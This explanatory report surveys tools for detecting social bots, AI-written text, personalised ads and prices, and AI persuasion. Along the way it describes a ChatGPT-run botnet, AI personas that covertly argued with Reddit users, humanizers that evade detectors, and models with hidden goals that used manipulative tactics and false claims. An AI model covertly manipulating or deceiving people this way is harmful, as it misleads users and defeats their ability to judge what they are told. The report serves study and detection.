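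Here *p*(*s* | bot) is how often bots in the training data receive the score *s*, and 0.15 is the assumed share of Twitter accounts that are bots. That share came from the developers' own 2017 estimate of 9–15%. Gallwitz and Kreil object that the estimate relied on an earlier version of Botometer whose classifications nobody had checked by hand.

Version 4, released in 2020, used a separate classifier for each kind of bot, plus one for humans, because different kinds of bot have little in common. Fake followers, for example, stand out by how many accounts they follow, and political spambots by their emotional tone. The final score came from the classifier with the clearest result.

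*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Botometer was handling hundreds of thousands of queries a day by 2023. The tool depended on free access to Twitter's data. Kai-Cheng Yang, who led its development, told Tech Policy Press for *Twitter API changes set to disrupt public interest research* that even a very low price would destroy the model. In March 2023 Twitter began charging up to $42,000 a month for access, according to an opinion article in The Hill.

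The current version, Botometer X, no longer checks accounts live. Since June 2024, the tool has returned stored scores based on data from before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, a notice from OSoMe, the Indiana laboratory that runs it. Researchers can still get a new score if they supply the account's data themselves. Someone looking up an account created last month will find no score, and an old score may describe an account that has since changed hands.

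### How often was it wrong?

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) gave version 3 of Botometer a test that should have been easy. Their 4,134 accounts included German and American politicians, mostly self-declared bots, and accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. The researchers collected scores daily for three months in 2019, then weighted the sample so that 15% of the accounts were bots. They flagged every account that scored above 0.76 out of 1, a threshold from a published study of German politics.

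About 41% of the accounts the tool flagged belonged to humans, and it missed about 80% of the bots. These figures imply a false positive rate of only about 2.5%, which would be tolerable if the tool had caught most of the bots. At the same rates, if 1 account in 100 were a bot, only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be bots. The tool did worse on German politicians, who made up 76% of the flagged accounts when the researchers tested them alongside the self-declared bots. The result could also depend on the day an account was checked, since 27% of one group of bots had scores both above and below the threshold over the three months.

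A German study using Botometer reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 and got 51.8%. They took 109 of the flagged accounts at regular intervals from the list, inspected each by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had tweeted only once, and a single tweet was enough to give any new account a nearly maximum score.

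They also obtained a list of 197,971 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. Of the 121 they could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors and scientists writing under their real names. The other five were harmless accounts that used some automation, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs.

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best guess for the number of bots following the German parties is zero. But finding none in a sample of 109 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, or some 7,000 of the 270,572 flagged accounts. Bots may also have been more common among the 11 accounts in the vaccine sample that disappeared before anyone could inspect them. Even so, users would do better to ignore a tool's alarms if 97% of them are false.

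Some apparent improvements may also not have been real. In April 2018 Botometer flagged 47% of US Congress members on Twitter as bots. In May 2019 it flagged 0.4% of them, but still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of a German news agency. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect the developers had added the members of Congress to the training data as examples of humans.

Hays and colleagues help explain why detectors can do very well in tests but badly on real accounts. They found that in one of the most popular test datasets, a single yes/no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One such question was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had found people by searching for that word. A detector trained on this dataset could score very well without learning anything about bots.

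The researchers then trained classifiers on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans correctly identified. Guessing would score 50%. On seven of the datasets the classifiers scored between 52% and 62%. They did better on the other three, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

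### The developers' reply

Botometer's developers had already written that the tool performed poorly on new kinds of account, and had advised against treating every account above a fixed score as a bot. Two of them, Yang and Filippo Menczer, also co-wrote a reply to the critics, *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The paper argues that many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot, so critics who label such accounts human create false positives by changing the definition. It also objects to testing detectors on public figures' accounts, which staff often run and which don't represent ordinary users.

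The argument about definitions has some merit, since a few of the German accounts had posted automatically from games or other apps. But it doesn't justify the vaccine result, where 116 of 121 accounts showed no automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked a similar argument about the German politicians in their study. Only one of the 27 politicians Botometer had flagged used any automation, through a Facebook page that copied its posts to Twitter.

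Cresci and colleagues also call it unfair to train a simple rule on one dataset and then compare it with a general-purpose tool on that same dataset. But Hays and colleagues said explicitly that they did not intend their rules to be useful detectors. The rules exposed a flaw in the data, which remains regardless of which tool performs better.

The best objection to critics of bot detection is that they condemned the whole field after testing only detectors that judge accounts one at a time. Other methods look for groups of accounts that act together, for example by sharing the same links at the same times. These methods can catch bots that look normal individually, but they need data on many accounts, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

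### Bots that use language models

The fox8 botnet shows why group behaviour matters for spotting bots. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency and three dubious news sites. The accounts posted stolen selfies, and they followed and replied to one another.

The operator accidentally exposed the bots by letting them tweet some of ChatGPT's refusals, which can include the phrase "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had tweeted it. In a sample of 100, about three quarters probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, but some of the rest kept linking to the same three sites. They then collected every account from the search that linked to any of those sites.

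Botometer caught almost none of the 1,140 fox8 accounts. Yang and Menczer write that even human experts can't easily identify such an account by looking at it in isolation. Hand checks like those of Gallwitz and Kreil are therefore less reliable for newer accounts, although most of the accounts they checked dated from before ChatGPT. An operator can also avoid the mistake that exposed fox8 by using a simple filter for the telltale phrase.

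The University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView was harder to detect. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that researchers read the AI-written comments before posting them, so the accounts were only partly automated. But Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other people without telling the account holder.

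That detection rate is respectable, but it didn't help the people who had already argued with the accounts. Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators found out only because the researchers told them (Ho, 2025). A filter can hide an account for spam-like behavior without anyone learning that AI writes its comments.

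### Detectors of AI-written text

Someone who suspects that a bot wrote a reply can paste it into a detector of AI-written text, but early detectors were unreliable. OpenAI released a free one in January 2023, reporting that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Yang and Menczer had tried the classifier on Twitter in May 2023. It separated the fox8 bots from older human accounts fairly well in a test with equal numbers of each. But at the best threshold from that test, it flagged 815 of 1,986 random accounts. The researchers inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Short tweets caused many of the errors, since even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the threshold. GPTZero, a commercial detector, made the opposite error, giving nearly every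 fox8 tweet a score close to zero, including those that contained ChatGPT's refusals.

Early detectors were also unfair to people writing in a second language. When Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, 89 of the essays were wrongly flagged as AI-written by at least one detector. The same detectors made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

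Pangram, a detector from an American company, uses a different training method, which its developers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, described in a 2024 technical report. For each human text, they have a language model write another of similar length on the same subject, so that the detector can't rely on the topic to tell them apart. They then run the detector on a large collection of human writing, generate AI counterparts to the texts it wrongly flags, and train it again. This targets the plain or formulaic human prose that earlier tools misclassified. The company reports that Pangram is not biased against non-native speakers.

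Pangram has also done well in independent testing. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open-source detector on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and on AI-written counterparts from four language models. The passages included news articles, reviews, CVs and extracts from novels. On medium and long passages, Pangram missed almost none of the AI texts and wrongly flagged almost none of the human ones. It remained accurate on passages of under 50 words. It was the only one of the four detectors that could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing many AI texts.

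A flagged text is much more likely to be AI-written when the false positive rate is this low. The table compares OpenAI's withdrawn classifier with a hypothetical detector that catches 99% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones.

| Share of texts that are AI-written | Alarms that are right, OpenAI's 2023 classifier | Alarms that are right, 99% detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 74% | over 99% |
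| 1 in 10 | 24% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 67% |

Rewording AI text used to defeat detectors easily. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing program that cut the detection rate of a well-known detector, DetectGPT, from 70% to 5%, with the false positive rate held at 1%. Companies now sell "humanizers" that do the same. When Jabarian and Imas passed their AI texts through one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all of them.

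The tests covered one humanizer and the models of early 2025, so anyone checking text from a newer model depends on Pangram having updated its detector. Detecting AI text also has a mathematical limit, but Pangram's results suggest that ordinary AI prose was still far from it.

Some people can recognize AI-written text without a tool. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer showed 300 English articles, half of them AI-written, to people who often use language models for writing. When five of these readers judged each article, the majority was wrong about only one, even though the researchers had paraphrased or humanized some of the AI texts. The readers noticed stock vocabulary and formulaic structure, which build up over a whole article. Both readers and detectors have much less evidence for judging a two-line reply on social media.

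### What a correct verdict leaves out

Even with a perfect detector, most users would not learn everything they want to know, because bots and AI-written text can serve harmless purposes. Some bots post disaster warnings or new research papers, while others spread propaganda. A text detector may correctly flag a comment as AI-written when its author only wanted help with their English. EditLens, a model built by Pangram's researchers, estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. This may help distinguish polishing from wholesale generation, but it can't show why someone used AI.

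A "human" verdict isn't evidence of good intent either. Yang and colleagues point out that people run some of the accounts in coordinated campaigns. An accurate bot check would classify a paid propagandist who types every word as human.

Recognizing the accounts on r/ChangeMyView as bots would have helped users mainly by letting them dismiss the accounts' invented life stories. They still wouldn't have known who was behind the accounts. Whether an AI label makes an argument less persuasive is a separate question.

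People can also call opponents "bots" to dismiss them. Hays and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to judge an account a bot if they disagreed with its opinions. A detector with many false positives makes such suspicions seem supported by evidence.

### Proving that someone is a person

In proof-of-personhood schemes, people show they are human, so nobody has to detect bots from their behaviour. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". A government or other trusted body would check that someone is a real person and give them one digital credential. A website could then use cryptography to confirm that a visitor holds a credential and hasn't already used it to open another account there, without learning who they are.

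World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already offers something similar. A device photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code, which the system compares with earlier codes to stop anyone enrolling twice. Regulators have objected to this data collection, and Spain's data protection authority temporarily halted it in Spain in March 2024.

A credential shows that a person opened the account, but not that the person writes its posts. The owner can hand the account to an AI or sell it. The main benefit of credentials is that they make fake accounts harder to create in large numbers. If Reddit had allowed only one account per credential, the Zurich team would have needed 34 willing people to open its 34 accounts, but it could still have used a single account to pose as a trauma counsellor.

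If sites required credentials, people who couldn't get one or didn't trust the issuer would lose access. Yang and Menczer mention a narrower option, in which a platform asks an account for proof only before showing its post to a large audience. That would have caught few of the AI comments on r/ChangeMyView, because each was a reply to one person. In May 2025, a few weeks after the experiment became public, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced plans to use outside companies to check that users are human.

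## How can someone discover that an ad, price or feed was chosen for them?

People usually can't tell on their own that an ad, price or feed was chosen for them, because personalisation (fitting a message, price or selection to data about one person) shows up only when someone compares what different people receive. A tracker blocker can limit the data companies collect, but it can't show what they do with the data they already have.

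To make these comparisons, researchers can create test profiles that differ in one trait and check whether the results differ too, or they can ask real people to share what appears on their screens.

### Test profiles

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) describes AdFisher, a program that runs experiments on Google's ads. In May 2014 it opened 1,000 fresh browser profiles and set half to female and half to male on Google's Ad Settings page, which lists what Google has inferred about a user. All the profiles then visited the same 100 job sites and collected ads from the Times of India's website.

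AdFisher learned to predict a profile's gender setting from the ads shown to 900 profiles, then predicted it correctly for 93% of the other 100. The biggest difference was in ads for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000. These ads appeared 1,852 times to male profiles and 318 times to female ones.

Four other experiments on gender found no significant difference. When the researchers repeated the original experiment in July, the coaching ads appeared far less often. Male profiles saw them 48 times and female profiles never did, which was too little data to draw a conclusion. The researchers also couldn't tell whether Google or the advertiser had caused the difference in May.

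Changing one trait at a time is a slow way to find which of several hundred emails triggered an ad. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) instead copied a user's data into several "shadow accounts", each holding a different subset. If an ad often appears in the accounts that contain an email about debt, and rarely in the others, that email probably triggered it. Ten accounts can be combined in over 1,000 ways, and each email can be placed in a different combination, so the number of accounts needed grows much more slowly than the number of emails.

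In tests on Gmail ads, Amazon recommendations and YouTube suggestions, XRay had a detection rate of 80–90%, and 80–90% of the links it reported were correct. Some of the same researchers followed it in 2015 with Sunlight, which uses one part of the data to guess what an ad targets and another part to test the guess. They found Gmail ads that seemed to target emails on sensitive subjects such as health, which Google's policies prohibited.

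XRay's developers imagined a Gmail plugin that would label each ad with the emails it targeted. But the user would need a couple of dozen shadow accounts, which companies make hard to create. XRay also assumes that the company doesn't look for these accounts and disable them.

### Pooling what volunteers see

In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica released a browser extension that collected political ads from volunteers' Facebook pages. The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) describes New York University's Ad Observer as an outgrowth of that work. Ad Observer sent ads, with Facebook's explanation of why the volunteer was seeing them, to a public database called the Ad Observatory. Who Targets Me, a British project that also started in 2017, shows volunteers which political parties are targeting them and collects data for researchers.

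A small example shows how researchers can infer targeting from such data. Suppose 12 volunteers, six of them over 60, share the ads they see. Five see an ad for a funeral plan, and all five are over 60. There are 792 possible groups of five volunteers, and only six of those groups are made up entirely of people over 60. If age had nothing to do with who saw the ad, all five viewers would be over 60 less than 1% of the time.

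The strength of that evidence depends on how many comparisons the researchers made. If they checked 40 such ads against ten traits that each split the group in half, they would make 400 comparisons, and about three would look this suspicious by luck alone.

Even if older volunteers really do see an ad more often, that doesn't prove the advertiser chose people by age. The older volunteers might all read a gardening site that shows the ad to every visitor, or the platform may have made the choice. In 2019 Muhammad Ali and colleagues showed that Facebook's delivery system could send an ad mostly to men or mostly to women when the advertiser had asked for neither. Test profiles show causes better because researchers decide which profile gets which trait, but these profiles lack the years of history that real people have.

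Volunteers can also miss narrowly targeted ads. If an ad reaches 1 person in 10,000, there is about a 61% chance that nobody in a random panel of 5,000 people sees it.

*Beyond content analysis* (2019) presents a method closer to an end-user tool. It counts how many people see an ad and how many websites show it to the same person. An ad that one person sees on many websites but few others see is probably targeted.

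ProPublica drew on ads shown to volunteers when it reported in 2018 that 15 employers, including Uber, had advertised jobs on Facebook to only one sex. The NYU researchers said their work had exposed systematic flaws in Facebook's public archive of political ads.

Pooling what people see works for feeds too. For its Citizen Browser project, The Markup paid a panel of Americans to share what Facebook showed them. In January 2021, it reported that Facebook was still recommending political groups to panel members, even though the company had promised to stop. The Markup also published a page where anyone could compare the news shown to different groups, such as Biden and Trump voters.

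In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of each feed that doesn't use profiling. People can compare this with the profiled version themselves to see roughly what profiling changes, although some posts will differ only because time has passed.

### Are the platforms' own explanations accurate?

Platforms' explanations have often left out important information. In another AdFisher experiment, 500 profiles visited websites about substance abuse and 500 did nothing. Google then showed the first group ads for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, 16% of all the ads they received, and never showed them to the second group. Yet Google's Ad Settings page listed no interests for any of the profiles.

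The result held up in three further experiments that July. Datta and colleagues suggest that the centre may have been advertising to people who had visited its website, which was on the list. Someone checking the page would still have found no sign that their browsing was affecting their ads. The page did give users some control, since removing an interest in dating from a profile there reduced the number of dating ads shown.

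Athanasios Andreou and colleagues tested Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button in 2018. They bought ads and compared the targeting criteria they had chosen with the explanations Facebook gave users. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When an ad targeted several characteristics, Facebook named at most one, and seemed to pick the one that the most users shared. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that applied to almost everyone.

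These tests are old, and both companies have since changed their pages. EU law now requires platforms to state the main criteria behind each ad. But users still can't check the explanation without outside evidence like that from these tests.

### How Facebook cut off the NYU researchers

Facebook had obstructed volunteer tools before. In January 2019 it changed its site's code, which stopped ProPublica's extension, Who Targets Me and a similar Mozilla tool from collecting Facebook's ad explanations. In October 2020 it told the NYU team to shut down Ad Observer, and the team refused.

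On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, pages and access to its platform. Clark (2021) explained the company's decision in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, writing that the project had collected data by unauthorised means and that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

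Two days later the FTC rejected the second reason. Levine, the agency's acting head of consumer protection, called it inaccurate in a public letter to Mark Zuckerberg and noted that Facebook had since acknowledged this. The order allowed exceptions "for good-faith research in the public interest", according to an Associated Press story by Gordon.

Facebook had some reason to be cautious, because it had paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app harvested data from millions of users. But volunteers had chosen to install Ad Observer, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that the researchers took precautions to avoid collecting names, user numbers and lists of friends. A commentary in Tech Policy Press points out that the people who hadn't consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public.

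The extension ran in the volunteers' browsers, so disabling the researchers' accounts didn't stop it. Fortune (2021) reports that it was still sending data, although the team had lost access to Facebook's archive of political ads. Other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the team lost access to it too.

Facebook said researchers could use its own data instead. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2021) cites reports that this data covered only the three months before the November 2020 election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. Ads with so few viewers may be the most narrowly targeted, and outsiders have the least chance of finding them by other means.

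### Comparing prices

Prices are easier to compare than ads, because two shoppers can look up the same item at the same time. In 2017 Costas Iordanou and colleagues presented the Price $heriff, a browser add-on that automates the comparison. The user selects a price, and the add-on requests the same page through other users' browsers and shows the prices they receive.

About 1,000 people used the Price $heriff over several months. It identified shops that charged different prices in different countries, and a few that charged different prices within one country. The researchers concluded that those few were testing prices on random customers and not using personal data.

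Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), written with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, reports similar results for the American grocery delivery company Instacart. In five tests in September 2025, volunteers, most of them on video calls, put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their Instacart baskets at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices but didn't buy anything. Of 437 people who submitted data, 193 provided screenshots complete enough to use.

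About 74% of the items had more than one price. At a Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. For items whose prices varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%. Instacart's website had told retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

The researchers found no evidence that prices depended on a shopper's age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart, although a sample of 193 people spread over five tests could easily miss a small effect. Instacart said it assigned prices to shoppers at random and used no personal data in these tests, but that brands advertising on its platform might use data on people's behaviour to decide who gets a discount.

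Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is probably too high for most families because it uses the full gap between cheap and expensive baskets. If prices are assigned at random, a family would pay more on some items and less on others. The comparison also can't show which price is normal. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, so the others may have gotten a discount.

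After the investigation, Instacart stopped offering retailers the price-testing technology, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* quotes Instacart as saying that families who shop for the same items at the same time and store now see the same prices. Unlike a price-checking tool, which helps only the people who use it, this change also helped shoppers who had never heard of the tests.

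### New York's disclosure law

Since November 2025, New York State has required businesses to tell customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price. The notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Proskauer, a law firm, notes that the law defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. Businesses that break the law first get a warning, then face penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Duane Morris' *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026).

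Shoppers learn something from the notice that they could hardly find out alone, but they don't learn what to do about it. Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice doesn't specify which data the business used or whether the price went up or down. The National Retail Federation, a trade group that challenged the law in court, complains that the wording makes ordinary loyalty discounts sound sinister. Both criticisms are fair, because the notice is the same whether the customer gets a bargain or pays extra. If Instacart's account of its tests is right, the tests probably wouldn't have required a notice, because random price differences don't use personal data.

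The state's attorney general still advises people to compare prices, Newsday reports. Her suggestions include checking whether other people get the same price online and whether a price changes after someone shops for the product.

Some lawmakers have since moved from requiring disclosure to passing bans. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill to ban prices based on personal data, with exceptions for loyalty schemes and discounts for groups such as teachers (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). The governor had not signed it by mid-November, when New York City's council passed its own ban. Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle already had bans (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*).

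Consumer Reports warns in *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* that the city's ban still lets shops use a customer's purchase history to decide which discounts to offer them. Someone also has to discover violations before a ban can be enforced. Smalley writes that public evidence of personalised pricing is limited, and that in October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Unlike a shopper with a browser extension, a regulator can demand to see how a company calculates a price.

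### Can people learn to recognise ads aimed at them?

In *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) tried to improve people's judgement instead of giving them software. In their first experiment, 284 British women aged 18 to 40 looked at ten beauty ads. Five were designed for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five for introverts. The women said whether each ad targeted their own personality.

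Beforehand, half of the women answered eight questions about how extraverted they were and saw how they compared with other people. The other half did the same for how readily they engage with technology, a trait unrelated to the ads. A second experiment, with 544 people, tested parts of the procedure separately.

| What participants did before judging the ads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
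| Answered questions on extraversion and saw their result | 90% |
| Answered questions on technology and saw their result | 64% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Read about extraversion and answered questions, but saw no result | 83% |
| Only read about extraversion | 72% |
| Read about the technology trait and answered questions, but saw no result | 67% |
| Only read about the technology trait | 70% |

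Telling people which trait the ads targeted made almost no difference to how well they recognized ads aimed at them. They had to think about how strongly they had that trait, and seeing their questionnaire result seemed to help further. The questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no cooperation from a platform, so a website or even a printed leaflet could offer it.

But the task was easier than spotting targeted ads in real life. Participants knew that every ad targeted a personality type, and half of the ads matched their own. They only had to judge whether an ad's style suited them, not whether an advertiser had selected them. An ad for extraverts looks the same to an extravert whether the company chose her or showed it to everyone.

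If someone could classify ads with 90% accuracy in daily life, and 1 ad in 10 targeted their personality, only half of the ads they identified as targeted would be. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues didn't test whether people who recognise a targeted ad are less likely to be persuaded by it.

### Private conversations with AI

These methods only partly work for conversations with AI assistants. Many people can receive the same ad or look up the same product, so volunteers can compare what they see. But an assistant may word its reply differently even when the same person repeats a question, so two users' conversations will differ whether or not the assistant is steering either of them.

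Volunteers could compare what an AI assistant's replies recommend or leave out, such as which hotel comes first or whether the assistant mentions a refund. They would need many conversations on the same subject and have to share much more private material than a list of ads. Ad Observer could record an ad without the volunteer's name or friends, but the personal details in a conversation may have shaped the assistant's reply, so removing them could destroy the evidence.

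Test profiles are more promising. Researchers can ask the same question repeatedly from two accounts that differ in one trait and count the results. Suppose an assistant recommends a particular loan in 12 of 20 conversations with one profile and 4 of 20 with the other. Chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. Longer conversations are harder to test because each question depends on the previous reply, so the two accounts soon end up asking different questions.

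A user can run a small test by repeating a question in a chat that doesn't use their stored history. If the advice differs consistently over several attempts, the history is probably affecting it, though perhaps only by making it more relevant.

Comparing what different users see can't expose steering that affects everyone equally. If an airline tells its assistant to promote vouchers over refunds, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, every customer may get the same bad advice. To notice the problem, customers would need to get advice from an assistant without that instruction or already know they were entitled to a refund.

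## What would a detector of AI persuasion have to detect?

A tool that reads someone's conversation with an AI assistant could look for manipulative wording, tailoring based on personal data, false or selectively chosen facts, or an undisclosed goal. Manipulative wording and false claims appear in the text, although recognising a false claim requires an outside source. Advice that is tailored, selective or driven by a hidden goal often reads the same as honest advice.

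### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. That includes a doctor's advice, so a tool that flagged all persuasion would go off constantly. Most users would want a warning only about manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) raises a problem for definitions based on hidden influence. People commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are obvious. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery, which leads someone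 into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or too much attention to something unimportant. Others also count pressure that falls short of coercion.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask whether an AI system's training rewarded it for influencing people, whether it plans for that influence, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether the influence harms them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, since influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't.

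These accounts give different answers in cases that a detector would meet.

| Case | Why it may be manipulative | Why it may not be |
|---|---|---|
| A form registers people as organ donors unless they opt out | It relies on inertia | It may do good |
| A campaign shows graphic pictures of smoking's effects | It works on emotion and may add no information | The danger is real |
| A surgeon says 90% of patients survive, not that 10% die | It exploits how people react to framing | The surgeon has to put it one way or the other |
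| A teenager nags for a phone | It applies pressure | The teenager hides nothing |

A detector could use a broad definition that covers hiding aims, misleading people and exploiting their weaknesses. But it can't answer Carroll and colleagues' questions directly from a conversation, because the answers depend on how the system was trained, how it works internally, what the user understands and what would have happened otherwise. It has to look for indirect signs instead.

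### Manipulative wording

The most obvious sign is wording that plays on fear or guilt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an AI model uses such tactics and whether they work. The Google DeepMind study involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who either read information cards or discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a covert goal of promoting one side.

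The model used specific manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only the covert goal and told not to deceive anyone. If each reply in the second case had the same independent chance of containing such a tactic, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. A perfect detector of manipulative wording would therefore miss most of these conversations, even though the model had a covert goal in all of them.

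The conversations a detector catches might not be the ones that most change people's beliefs or behaviour. More frequent manipulative tactics were not consistently associated with greater change, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

A detector that looked for persuasive wording in general would cause false alarms. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with AI models, found that the models persuade mainly through logic, evidence and structured reasoning. An assistant with a hidden agenda can use the same style.

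### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry AI models will do, made little difference to how persuasive the models were in the largest test so far. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 AI models and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

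Some models were given the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it. Others were trained on personal data that also included age, gender and party, or used that data to choose between possible replies. On average, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by only 0.43 points, and no method increased it by more than one point.

A model told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the experiments, methods that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, and each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

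*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find a much larger benefit from personal data. In the study, 900 Americans debated a person or GPT-4 online for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after debating GPT-4 with this data than after debating a person without it. GPT-4 without the data was not clearly more persuasive than human opponents.

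The paper originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with personal data than without it. The researchers withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) puts the advantage at 48.7% higher odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment therefore can't establish that personal data helped, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit.

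Differences in study design explain much of the apparent conflict. The 81.2% figure compares personalised AI with human debaters, so it combines the effect of personal data with the effect of using AI. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with and without personalisation and had far more participants. The debate experiment also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, while the most fact-heavy model in the British experiments made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Personal data may matter more when there is little room for facts, but neither study tested this.

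Other results are mixed too. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

Even when personal data makes an AI more persuasive, a detector may find no sign that the AI used it. In the debates, GPT-4's writing style was very similar with and without the data. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 used the data to choose which issues to raise, but no one can tell from a single debate which issues it would have raised without the data.

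Personal data can also come from sensors. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. In some conversations the chatbot secretly received these measurements, and participants rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it did. In those conversations alone, the chatbot was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the measurements may not explain the whole difference. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the data, compared with 92% when it didn't. Someone who saw only one conversation would have no reason to find the lower rate suspicious.

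### False and selective facts

If AI persuades mainly with factual claims, a tool could check them. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from their experiments. The model judged 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions were less accurate than average. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of those were inaccurate, or between six and seven. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate, or about one. Fact-checking would therefore catch more errors from the most persuasive systems.

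But the errors don't seem to make these systems persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. An operator (the business that deploys an assistant and writes its standing instructions) could probably avoid many false claims and keep much of the persuasive effect.

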